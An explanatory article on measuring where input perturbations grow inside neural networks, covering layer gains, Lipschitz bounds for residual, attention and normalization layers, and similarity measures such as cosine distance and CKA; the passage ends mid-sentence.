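# Tracing where the effect of an input perturbation is amplified inside a neural network

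## What it means for a network to amplify a perturbation

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. For a given input, each layer takes in a vector of numbers, transforms it and passes on the result, which is called the layer's activation. A small change to the input, such as faint noise in a photograph or a typo in a question, changes the activations too. This change can fade on its way through the layers or grow until the network gives a different answer.

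Localization means finding the layers or components where a perturbation grows or takes effect. It matters in practice because a company that runs a model may want to monitor its activations for signs that the kind of input has changed or that someone has interfered with the model. The layers where disturbances grow may not be the best place to watch, even though they seem the natural choice, and a three-layer network is enough to show why.

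### The clean run and the perturbed run

The basic method is to run the network on the original input (the clean run) and on the changed input (the perturbed run), record the activations from both runs, and subtract one set from the other at each layer.

In an image classifier, a layer's activation is usually a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that mark where some pattern occurs in the picture. Most language models are transformers, which instead keep a running vector, the residual stream, for every position in the text. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes each layer as having an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP block, which works on one position at a time. Each block reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output to the stream. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*,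 Farid (2026) writes the update as x + f(x), repeated over 6 to about 100 layers.

Because a transformer block adds its output to the residual stream, a block that produces the same output in both runs leaves the difference between their streams unchanged. To shrink the difference, a layer has to write something that cancels at least part of it.

Subtraction also needs matching positions, but two texts often differ in length. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, compare the runs at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, first average the activations over all positions. Averaging covers the whole text but can dilute a large change at one word.

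### Kinds of perturbation

Random noise has no target, so researchers mostly use it as a baseline. Image corruptions imitate flaws in real photographs, such as blur or sensor grain. An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation to make the network fail. In the fast gradient sign method, a common attack that needs little compute, the attacker determines whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then shifts each pixel in that direction by the same small amount. Other attacks change a single pixel by a lot.

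Text comes in discrete pieces, so no edit to it is arbitrarily small. Labiosa and colleagues use typos and simulated scanning errors, each affecting 5% of characters, as well as altered spacing, swapped capitals, speech-like misspellings and homophones. Hu and colleagues use rewrites meant to leave the task unchanged, such as adding an irrelevant detail to a question or recasting a sentence in the "it was X that" form. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports that meaning-preserving changes flipped the answer in 33.5% of cases for a Llama-3 model and 45.1% for a Mistral model. Researchers who want finer control can instead perturb the vectors that represent the text at the network's input. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), Jaca, Török and Benedek add random vectors of a fixed, tiny length to them.

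A backdoor trigger is a phrase or image patch that someone has linked to a hidden behavior, usually during training. It may look like any other small edit, but the network has learned to react to it.

### The gain, absolute and relative

Write h for the activation of a layer in the clean run and h′ for its activation in the perturbed run. The difference at that layer is δ = h′ − h, and its size ‖δ‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of that vector. The gain of a layer is the size of the difference after it divided by the size before it:

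gain = ‖δ after‖ / ‖δ before‖

A gain above 1 is amplification and a gain below 1 is damping. The gain of a whole network is the product of the gains of its layers. Hu and colleagues, who use this ratio across a window of several layers, stress that it describes one observed pair of runs and does not bound the gain for other pairs. The Lipschitz constant does provide that bound, because it is the largest gain a function can give to any difference.

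Layers in image networks differ in width, and a vector with more entries tends to be longer, which complicates comparisons between layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by dividing the squared size of the difference by the number of entries. Its amplification ratio compares squared sizes, so between layers of equal width a ratio of 4 corresponds to a gain of 2.

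The more important choice is whether to measure the difference on its own or as a fraction of the activation, ‖δ‖ / ‖h‖. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), for example, estimates this fraction at each layer. The relative gain is the factor by which the fraction changes from one layer to the next. It equals the absolute gain divided by the growth of the activation, and in transformers that growth is large.

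*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple argument for expecting the residual stream to lengthen with depth. If each of L layers adds an independent random vector of length 1 to the stream, the sum has a length of about √L. A later layer then has to write a longer vector to have the same influence, which lengthens the stream further. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites measurements of exponential growth along the layers in several models. According to *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the stream grows by a factor of 4.3 over the measured layers of GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. If a difference doubles over those layers of GPT-2 small, its absolute gain is 2, but its relative gain is 2 / 4.3, or about 0.47, which means it has shrunk by more than half relative to the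 stream.

The absolute and relative differences both correspond to signals in the network. According to Jaca and colleagues' analysis, normalization divides a small difference by the size of the activation and removes the part that points along the activation, so the next block receives approximately the relative difference. The residual path carries the absolute difference past the block. A claim that a network amplifies a perturbation at layer 20 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure was used.

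### A three-layer example

In a simple example, a network's activations have two coordinates and its three layers are plain matrices. Layer 1 is diag(0.5, 2), which halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. Layer 2 is [[0, 1], [4, 0]], which swaps the coordinates and multiplies the old first one by 4. Layer 3 is diag(3, 0.5). The clean input is (1, 1), and the perturbation adds 0.1 to the first coordinate.

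| Stage | Clean run | Perturbed run | Difference | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1) | (1.1, 1) | (0.1, 0) | | |
| After layer 1 | (0.5, 2) | (0.55, 2) | (0.05, 0) | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| After layer 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 2.2) | (0, 0.2) | 4 | 2.9 |
| After layer 3 | (6, 1) | (6, 1.1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.23 |

All the growth happens at layer 2. The total gain is 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 1, so the difference is as large at the output as at the input, and comparing only those two would miss the growth. Relative to the clean activation, the difference has shrunk to less than a quarter of its original size, because the clean activation has grown from a length of 1.4 to 6.1.

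The perturbation's effect on the answer depends on the readout, the output quantity under study. If the readout is the first coordinate, the perturbation has no effect, because that coordinate is 6 in both runs. If the readout is the second coordinate, it changes by 0.1.

The gains in the table also apply only to this perturbation. Adding the 0.1 to the second input coordinate instead produces a difference of (0, 0.2) after layer 1, (0.2, 0) after layer 2 and (0.6, 0) at the output. The gains are now 2, 1 and 3, so layer 2, which was the only layer to amplify the first perturbation, leaves the size of this one unchanged.

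### Growth, cause and detection

It is tempting to ask which layer is responsible for a failure, as if that were one question. The example already separates three.

Where the difference grows has a clear answer for the perturbation in the table: layer 2, by either measure.

Measuring where a perturbation grows does not show where it causes the output to change. A standard test for the latter is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into the other to see whether the output changes. If the readout is the second coordinate, copying the whole clean activation into the perturbed run restores the clean output, whether the copy is made after layer 1, where the difference between the runs is smallest, or after layer 2, where it is largest. If the readout is the first coordinate, the perturbation does not change the output at all, despite the fourfold growth. Labiosa and colleagues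 draw a similar distinction for language models, between the layers whose activations a typo changes most and the layers where restoring the clean activation recovers the answer. They add another candidate for the "responsible" layers, those where a small trained add-on can compensate for the damage.

A monitor checking a suspicious input has no harmless original to subtract, so it can only compare the activation with what is normal. The best layer for detecting the perturbation therefore depends on how large the perturbation is relative to the ordinary variation in activations. Suppose that across ordinary inputs the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. Layer 1 halves both that variation and the perturbation, layer 2 multiplies both by 4, and layer 3 halves both again. The perturbation is a tenth of a standard deviation at every stage, so placing a monitor of this coordinate where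 the difference grows does not make detection easier. Real layers are less tidy, and some may stretch a perturbation more than they stretch ordinary variation, but that has to be measured separately.

Operators mainly worry about distribution shift and tampering. Distribution shift occurs when a model's inputs come to differ from those it was trained or calibrated on, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs starts to receive night scenes. Tampering means deliberately altering the model or its computation by planting a trigger, editing the weights or interfering while the model runs. Neither fits the paired comparison perfectly, because a night scene has no daytime original to compare it with, and someone can edit the weights without changing the input.

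A common kind of monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a property such as the presence of a trigger. Researchers often grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Hu and colleagues built a score to predict which rewrites would break a correct answer. Its AUROC on Qwen3-32B was 0.953, meaning it ranked a rewrite that broke the answer above one that did not about 95% of the time.

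AUROC does not determine the score at which a detector should raise an alarm. To set that threshold, an operator needs the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that trigger the alarm. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day produces 10,000 false alarms. Yun and colleagues set the threshold by scoring a batch of harmless inputs in advance. With 999 scores and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score. This method assumes that future harmless inputs resemble the batch, an assumption that fails under distribution shift.

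### The first layer-by-layer plots

Researchers began plotting adversarial differences through image networks in earnest in 2019, but Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) had already drawn such a plot in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* to find out why one of their defenses had failed. They had trained a denoiser to clean up attacked images before the classifier Inception v3 received them. On the stronger of two levels of attack aimed at that classifier, the denoiser cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 14.4% without it. They plotted the relative difference at each layer, averaged over 30 images, and found that the leftover noise grew through the layers until the difference at the top was nearly as large as for the untreated attack and far larger than for random noise. When they trained the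 denoiser to shrink the difference at the network's output instead, accuracy rose to 69.2%, even though the cleaned images now had more pixel noise than the attacked ones. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) compared clean and attacked feature maps side by side and showed the same build-up as visible clutter.

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, mapped how a change to one pixel spreads through a ResNet, an image network with residual connections. In a successful attack, the disturbance could cover more than a quarter of the last layer's map. But some failed attacks spread just as strongly, and one of these only lowered the network's confidence in the correct class from 100% to 99%. Averaged over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks, the size of the disturbance did not distinguish the two groups. This is fairly direct evidence, at least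 for this attack and this network, that how much a perturbation grows inside the network does not show how much it affects the output.

The layer where a perturbation appears to grow can depend on how the perturbation is measured. In *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019) followed 1,000 images through five classifiers using two measures: Euclidean distance, corrected for layer width, and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two activations. Euclidean distance stayed small through the convolutional layers and rose sharply at the final, fully connected layer. Cosine distance changed in the convolutional layers and nearly vanished at the final layer in four of the five networks.

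Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, computed the average difference between each neuron's responses to clean and adversarial inputs, treating each feature map as one neuron, and identified the most sensitive neurons in each layer. Park, Hohman and Chau (2019), in *NeuralDivergence*, built an interactive viewer that compares the activations of an attacked image with those of all the images in a class. In their example, an altered cat image that the network labels a dog produces activations quite different from those of most dog images. This is closer to a monitor's situation than the other plots are, because it compares the image with a population and doesn't need the clean original, but they demonstrate it on only one image and give no detection rate.

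The most informative of these experiments is probably the one in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (Rothauge, Hu and colleagues, 2019), because it held the size of the perturbation fixed and varied only its direction. Rothauge and colleagues sent adversarial changes and random noise of equal magnitude through a 110-layer ResNet, which has three stages. Both kinds mostly grew in the first two stages, the adversarial kind faster. In the third stage, the random differences shrank, while the adversarial ones jumped sharply near the end, even though fewer directions allow growth there than earlier in the network. Rothauge and colleagues attribute this to alignment. By the last unit, the adversarial difference pointed much more closely than the random one along the direction that the unit stretches most.

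## Upper limits on amplification: Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant limits the gain of every perturbation, including those nobody has tried. But the limits researchers can compute for deep networks are usually far above any gain they observe.

### Global and local constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. This is the global constant, and some functions have none. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give exp(x) as an example. Its slope grows without limit, so for any proposed K there is a pair of inputs with a larger gain. The function tanh(x) has a constant of 1, because its slope never exceeds 1.

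A local constant covers only pairs of inputs within some region, such as all images close to a given photograph. The region can shrink to a single point x. Near x, a smooth function turns a tiny input difference δ into an output difference of approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at x, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. The largest factor by which J can lengthen any vector is its largest singular value, or spectral norm, written ‖J‖. The local constant at x is therefore ‖J‖, the definition used in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024).

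These point values also determine the Lipschitz constant of any larger region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The function stretches each tiny step along the line from x to x′ by a factor of at most the largest ‖J‖ on that line, so the outputs are at most that value times ‖x − x′‖ apart. The region's Lipschitz constant is the least upper bound of ‖J‖ within it.

For a layer that multiplies its input by a fixed matrix W, the Jacobian is W everywhere, so the local and global constants are both ‖W‖. The usual way to compute ‖W‖ is power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by W and then by W's transpose, rescales the result, and repeats until the vector converges to the direction that W stretches most. Castin and colleagues use power iteration for attention layers without writing out the Jacobian, which would be a 76,800 × 76,800 matrix for 100 tokens of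 768 numbers each.

### The product bound for stacked layers

Computing the exact constant of a whole network is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works for networks in general. Researchers settle for an upper bound, and the simplest one works layer by layer. If layer g follows layer h, and their constants are K_g and K_h, then

‖g(h(x)) − g(h(x′))‖ ≤ K_g ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ K_g K_h ‖x − x′‖.

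Repeating the step for each remaining layer shows that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants.

Most layers apply an activation function after the matrix, so the bound must also include that function's Lipschitz constant. Luo (2025) derives this constant for several activation functions in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1, as does tanh. The sigmoid has a constant of 1/4, where earlier work had reported 1. GELU, a common choice in transformers, has a constant of about 1.13, so 32 GELUs in a row multiply the bound by 1.13³², or about 50. When the activation functions all have constants of 1 or less, the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is itself an upper bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this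 as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but warns that it can be overly conservative.

The three matrices of the opening example have spectral norms of 2, 4 and 3, so the product bound is 2 × 4 × 3 = 24, but the perturbation in the table had a total gain of 1. Part of the gap arises because the bound is loose. The product of the three matrices is [[0, 6], [1, 0]], whose largest singular value is 6, so the network's true Lipschitz constant is a quarter of the bound. No perturbation reaches a gain of 24, because none is stretched by the full norm of every layer. Layer 1 doubles the second coordinate, but layer 2 stretches the first coordinate most and leaves the size of the second unchanged. Layer 2 also puts its quadrupled output into the second coordinate, which layer 3 halves. The rest of the gap comes from the choice of perturbation, since a change to the first input coordinate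 has a gain of only 1, while a change to the second has the full gain of 6.

The product bound is exact only when the previous layer's output differs in the direction that the next layer stretches most, at every layer. These directions need not coincide. In the last unit of the ResNet that Rothauge and colleagues studied, adversarial differences came closer to this alignment than random ones did.

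Activation functions also make the product bound loose. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* attributes this to the bound holding for any activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, without using the narrower property that ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. For example, a small network can turn a number x into the pair (x, −x), apply the activation function to both and add the results. Each of its two matrices has a spectral norm of √2, so the bound is 2. If the activation function is the absolute value, the output is 2|x| and the bound is exact. If it is ReLU, the negative member of the pair is set to zero, so the output is |x| and the true constant is 1.

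### Observed gains as lower bounds

A region's Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the gain for any pair of inputs in it, so comparing a clean run with a perturbed one gives a lower bound on the local constant. The first perturbation in the example had gains of 0.5, 4 and 0.5 at layers whose constants are 2, 4 and 3, so its gain equaled the constant at layer 2 but was well below it at the other two layers. When a perturbation is not tiny, the observed gain can exceed ‖J‖ at the clean input. ‖J‖ must then be at least as large as the gain somewhere on the line between the two inputs.

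Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, used this to bound the Lipschitz constant from below and above. Their lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm over a set of real inputs, and their upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. They first trained a small ReLU classifier on points in a square and checked the bounds by computing the Jacobian at a million locations. The largest norm they found there was 144.2, compared with a lower bound of 135.8 and an upper bound of 389.1. The function changed fastest at the boundaries between classes, and because training points lie near those boundaries, the lower bound computed from the training data alone was close to the true value.

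For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart on a sample of 200,000 ImageNet photographs. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. To test whether the lower bound had missed the sensitive inputs, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 photographs with the highest Jacobian norms for a smaller ResNet and blended them into a million mixtures. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence that the upper bound is irrelevant for photographs and similar images, but it doesn't show how sensitive the network is on inputs unlike the data. They estimate that computing the lower bound on all of ImageNet takes nearly as much computation as training the network.

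Language models show the same gap. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a 145-million-parameter transformer while limiting the norms of its weight matrices. When the limit kept the bound for the whole model below 10, the model predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to loosen the limit until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴. Yet over a batch of 393,000 tokens, no entry of the activations in the model with the looser limit exceeded 160. Activations that small cannot be far enough apart for perturbations of ordinary size within that batch to have had gains anywhere near the bound.

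Small bounds may be more informative. Newhouse and colleagues also compared two image classifiers that each classified about 45% of clean images correctly. As the attacks grew stronger, the classifier with a bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy than the one with a bound of 7,618.8. They were trained with different optimizers and weight constraints, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bound.

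### Residual blocks

In a residual block, x + f(x), the function f can add at most K‖δ‖ to a difference of size ‖δ‖ if its constant is K. The constant of the whole block is then at most 1 + K, and a chain of L blocks has the bound

(1 + K₁)(1 + K₂) … (1 + K_L).

With K = 0.1 in each of 32 blocks, this allows a gain of up to 1.1³², or about 21. By the same reasoning, a block can cancel at most K‖δ‖, so if K is below 1, at least a fraction 1 − K of the difference remains after each block. With K = 0.1, at least 0.9³², or about 3%, remains after 32 blocks.

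What happens between those limits depends on the direction of the change that each block contributes. In every row below, f multiplies the size of the difference by exactly 0.1:

| Direction of the block's contribution, relative to the incoming difference | Gain per block | Gain over 32 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 1.1 | 21 |
| At right angles | 1.005 | 1.17 |
| Same and opposite, alternating | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.85 |
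| Opposite direction | 0.9 | 0.034 |

Emadi (2026) uses the alternating case as a counterexample in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*. It shows that the residual path, often credited with carrying signals safely through deep networks, does not guarantee this by itself, because the blocks can cancel what the path carries.

The bound also does not divide neatly among the blocks. Luo derives a bound for networks with skip connections by multiplying the constants along each route from input to output, then adding up the products. For the 32 blocks, the route that bypasses all of them contributes 1, and the 32 routes through a single block contribute 0.1 each, for a total of 4.2. The other 17 or so of the permitted 21 comes from routes through two or more blocks, so most of the worst-case growth cannot be assigned to any single block.

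### Self-attention

Applying the residual formula to a transformer requires a Lipschitz constant for its attention blocks, but Kim and colleagues proved that standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

In self-attention, each position computes a score for every position it can attend to by taking the dot product of its own query vector with that position's key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the value vectors. A perturbation can change the output through the value vectors or through the weights, but only amplification through the weights has no upper limit.

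The proof is easiest to follow when each of N positions holds a single number. Position i then gives position j the score a·xᵢ·xⱼ, where a is a learned number. If xᵢ is zero, all its scores are zero, all its weights are 1/N, and its output is the plain average of the inputs. At that point, the derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ is

a × (variance of the inputs) + 1/N.

The inputs can be arbitrarily far apart, so neither the variance nor the gain has an upper limit. For example, with a = 1 and inputs of 0, 100 and −100, raising the first input from 0 to 0.01 changes its scores from (0, 0, 0) to about (0, 1, −1), and its weights from a third each to about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Its output rises from 0 to about 57.5, a gain of about 5,750.

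Castin and colleagues recover a finite constant by limiting the inputs. If there are n tokens and none is longer than R, then the constant of one attention head is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n ),

where V is the matrix that produces the values and A combines the query and key matrices. For masked attention, in which a position sees only itself and earlier positions, as in text generators, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1. In both versions the bound grows like √n, so a text four times as long doubles it. When the term with R⁴ dominates, doubling the length of the tokens quadruples it.

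Much of the growth with n comes from copying. Suppose that all n positions attend only to one token, and that V leaves vectors unchanged. A change δ to that token then appears in all n outputs. Together, these n differences of size ‖δ‖ have length √n ‖δ‖, although no single output has changed by more than the input did. Emadi measures only the worst-affected token, and with that measure gets a bound that does not explicitly depend on text length. The two results are compatible, but a researcher who compares the clean and perturbed runs only at the last token will not see this kind of growth.

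Castin and colleagues tested real text by running passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news stories through BERT and GPT-2, two early transformers. The local constant grew roughly like the fourth root of n, so a text had to be about 16 times as long to double it. On inputs they constructed to be sensitive, the constant did grow like √n. In the trained GPT-2, however, it sometimes grew faster than √n. They suspect this is because the size of the model's tokens after normalization also varied with the length of the text, so R was not fixed.

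They also show that the unlimited gain found by Kim and colleagues occurs only for rather special inputs. If one scales up almost any fixed sequence of tokens, each position eventually puts all its attention weight on a single token, and a small perturbation no longer changes which one. The Lipschitz constant then settles at no more than ‖V‖√n. The exceptions include sequences with a token at exactly zero, as in Kim and colleagues' proof.

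None of these limits uses the attention weights themselves. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bring them in with the bound

‖J‖ ≤ ‖V‖ ( ‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ m ),

where X holds all the input tokens, P holds all the attention weights, and m is the largest spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian at any position. The first term in the brackets covers changes to the values and the second covers changes to the weights. At a position whose two largest weights are p₁ and p₂, they prove that the softmax Jacobian has a norm of at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This comes to 0.5, the maximum, when two tokens share the attention equally. It is 0.04 when one token has a weight of 0.98 and another has 0.02, and 0.01 when 100 tokens have equal weights. A position torn between two tokens is thus the sensitive case. Concentrated attention still has a cost in the first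 term, because ‖P‖ can rise to √n when every position attends to the same token.

In the worst case, this bound grows faster with n than the bound from Castin and colleagues. But on 5,000 ImageNet images in the vision transformer ViT-L, it was tighter in all heads and layers because m was small.

Whether evenly distributed attention is insensitive depends on how one measures the change in the scores. Yudin and colleagues use the combined length of all the score changes. Emadi lets every score move by up to a fixed amount and measures the total shift in attention weight. By that measure, 100 equal weights are as sensitive as possible, because half of the scores could rise while the other half fall. Attention can also become more focused and remain highly sensitive by this measure. In three 774-million-parameter models that Emadi tracked early in training, the average largest weight of a position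 rose from 0.010 to 0.174, yet at every sampled layer at least half of the sampled positions stayed within 0.5% of maximum sensitivity.

### What normalization layers contribute

The limit R on the length of token vectors comes from the normalization layers. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm is simpler and does not subtract the mean. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the outputs of both lie on an ellipsoid that depends only on the learned parameters, however large the input vector is. The attention blocks of a trained transformer therefore receive inputs of limited size, on which their Lipschitz constant is finite.

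Normalization also has its own gain, which is large for tokens whose entries have little spread. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) illustrates this with the tokens [1, 2, 3] and [10, 20, 30], which have the same output after normalization, and [100, 100, 100], which has a large norm but no spread, so normalization would divide by zero. Practical implementations prevent this by adding a small constant ε under the square root. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) shows that this is enough to give both LayerNorm and RMSNorm a finite global Lipschitz constant. The same paper notes that batch normalization, the usual choice in image networks, applies a fixed scale and offset after training, so it enters the product bound like any other matrix.

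Emadi's limit for the constant of LayerNorm is the largest entry of γ divided by √ε. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.00001, a common setting, that is 316. In most current transformers a normalization step precedes each attention and MLP block, and the bound for one layer is then

(1 + K_norm K_attention)(1 + K_norm K_MLP).

Even if attention and MLP blocks had constants of only 1, 32 such layers would have a bound of about 10¹⁶⁰. Bounds for whole transformers are so large partly because they must hold even for tokens whose entries are all nearly equal at every layer.

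For ordinary tokens, the gain of normalization is roughly γ divided by the spread, and *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* derives the same inverse relationship for the whole block that follows. Because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, a late block tends to have a smaller local Lipschitz constant than an early block with identical weights. If the spread grows by a factor of 4.3, as the norm does in GPT-2 small, the constant falls by the same factor. But the spread varies between tokens, and an average over the text can hide the most sensitive token, which is the one with the smallest spread.

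### What a layer's constant can locate

A layer's Lipschitz constant limits how much the layer can amplify a perturbation, so it is useful for ruling layers out. If the constant is below 1, no perturbation can grow in that layer, and a residual block with K = 0.1 can change the size of a difference by at most 10% in either direction. An operator can also compute the constants of fixed weight matrices without any inputs, before the model receives its first request. Some backdoor defenses use this to look for single channels with unusually high constants.

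A high constant for a layer, by contrast, does not show that the layer amplifies a given perturbation. Layer 2 of the example has the highest constant of the three layers but amplified only one of the two perturbations, so ranking the layers by their constants would have been wrong for the other.

The ranking can even result from arbitrary scaling. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a layer's weights and offsets by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without changing the output for any input. This multiplies the first layer's Lipschitz constant by 10 and divides the second's by 10. Absolute gains change by the same factors, but relative gains stay the same. Differences between the spectral norms of layers in such a network can therefore reflect how training happened to distribute the scale between them.

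The Jacobian at an actual input is more informative than a bound over all inputs, because it also gives the directions that the layer stretches most, and a researcher can check how closely the observed difference follows them. A simple measure of this is the observed gain divided by the local constant. For the first perturbation in the example, this ratio is 25% at layer 1, 100% at layer 2 and 17% at layer 3, and for the second it is 100%, 25% and 100%. Lyapunov exponents are even further from a worst-case measure, because they average growth over many layers. With all of these approaches, a researcher has to run the network on a particular perturbation to find where it grows.

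## Comparing clean and perturbed representations with similarity measures

After recording the clean and perturbed activations, a researcher needs a similarity measure to reduce them to one number per layer. Every common measure discards part of the difference between them, so a plot of divergence across layers depends on the measure as well as the network.

### Measures for a single input

The Euclidean distance ‖h′ − h‖ is the size of the difference δ used so far. It ignores the direction of δ and, unlike the relative difference, also ignores the size of the activation.

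Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the two activations:

1 − (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Cosine distance is 0 when the clean and perturbed activations point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. It is unaffected by changes in length. Suppose the clean activation is h = (3, 4). If a perturbation doubles it to (6, 8), the Euclidean distance is 5 and the cosine distance is 0. If the perturbation swaps the coordinates to give (4, 3), the Euclidean distance is only 1.4, but the cosine distance is 0.04. The two measures rank these changes in opposite orders, so the perturbation's effect can appear to grow in different layers depending on the measure, as it did in Yoon, Kim and Jang's image classifiers.

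In a transformer with RMSNorm, cosine distance reflects what the next block receives better than Euclidean distance does. But when one coordinate is large in every activation, cosine distance becomes insensitive to changes in the others. For example, the cosine distance between (100, 1) and (100, −1) is only 0.0002, even though the second coordinate has changed sign, and the output would change sign too if the readout were that coordinate.

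A third measure compares predictions. The logit lens passes an intermediate activation through the model's final normalization and output layer, as if the remaining blocks did not exist, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Let p be this prediction in the clean run, q the prediction in the perturbed run and m their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where KL(p ‖ m) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ).

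It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no token in common. It does not capture differences in activations that leave the output layer's predictions unchanged, even if those differences would affect a later block. The output layer was trained on the last layer's activations, so its predictions from an early layer may have little to do with the model's final prediction.

A larger Jensen-Shannon divergence does not necessarily mean that the answer changed. If the probabilities of two candidate tokens go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.09 bits and the top token stays the same. If they go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is 0.0003 bits, but the top token changes.

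### Building CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) works on a batch of inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it to compare different networks. The fifth neuron of one network has no particular relation to the fifth neuron of another, so subtracting their activations would be meaningless. CKA instead measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then compares the two patterns of similarity. Applied to a clean and a perturbed run of one layer, the calculation has four steps:

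1. Run n inputs through the network. Stack their clean activations as the rows of a matrix X and their perturbed activations, in the same order, as the rows of a matrix Y.
2. Center both matrices by subtracting from each column its mean over the n inputs.
3. Compute the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j. It is large and positive if both deviate from the average in the same direction.
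4. Multiply K and L entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the two matrices, where the size is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The result is the cosine similarity of the two Gram matrices. An equivalent formula uses the centered activations directly:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the size from step 4, not the spectral norm. This is linear CKA, the usual version. Other versions replace the dot product with another similarity measure, but Kornblith and colleagues found that this made little difference in most of their experiments.

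In the simplest example, a layer has one neuron, whose activations for three inputs are 1, 2 and 3 in the clean run and 11, 12 and 13 in the perturbed run. Centering turns both into −1, 0 and 1, so both Gram matrices are

[[1, 0, −1], [0, 0, 0], [−1, 0, 1]].

The products of matching entries add up to 4, and each matrix has a size of 2, so CKA is 4 / (2 × 2) = 1. By this measure the runs are identical, although every activation moved by 10. Other perturbations of the same three inputs give:

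| Perturbed activations | Average movement | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 12, 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The perturbation that moves the activations least has the lowest CKA. CKA ignores a shift common to all inputs, a uniform rescaling, and any rotation or reflection of the whole set of activations. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure for comparing separately trained networks should ignore rescaling and rotation. But the clean and perturbed runs use the same network, where every neuron keeps its role, so ignoring these changes discards useful information. In the third row of the table, the first and third inputs have exchanged activations. A readout of this neuron would exchange their answers, but CKA stays at 1.

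When used for monitoring, CKA cannot detect a camera fault or backdoor trigger that adds the same vector to every activation in a batch. Comparing the mean activations of the clean and perturbed runs would reveal this shift, so it makes sense to report the difference in means alongside CKA.

### Outliers and dominant directions

CKA can also fall sharply when very little has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived what happens when some of the activations in a batch move a long way in one direction while the others stay put. If a single input out of n moves, their formula for the limit becomes

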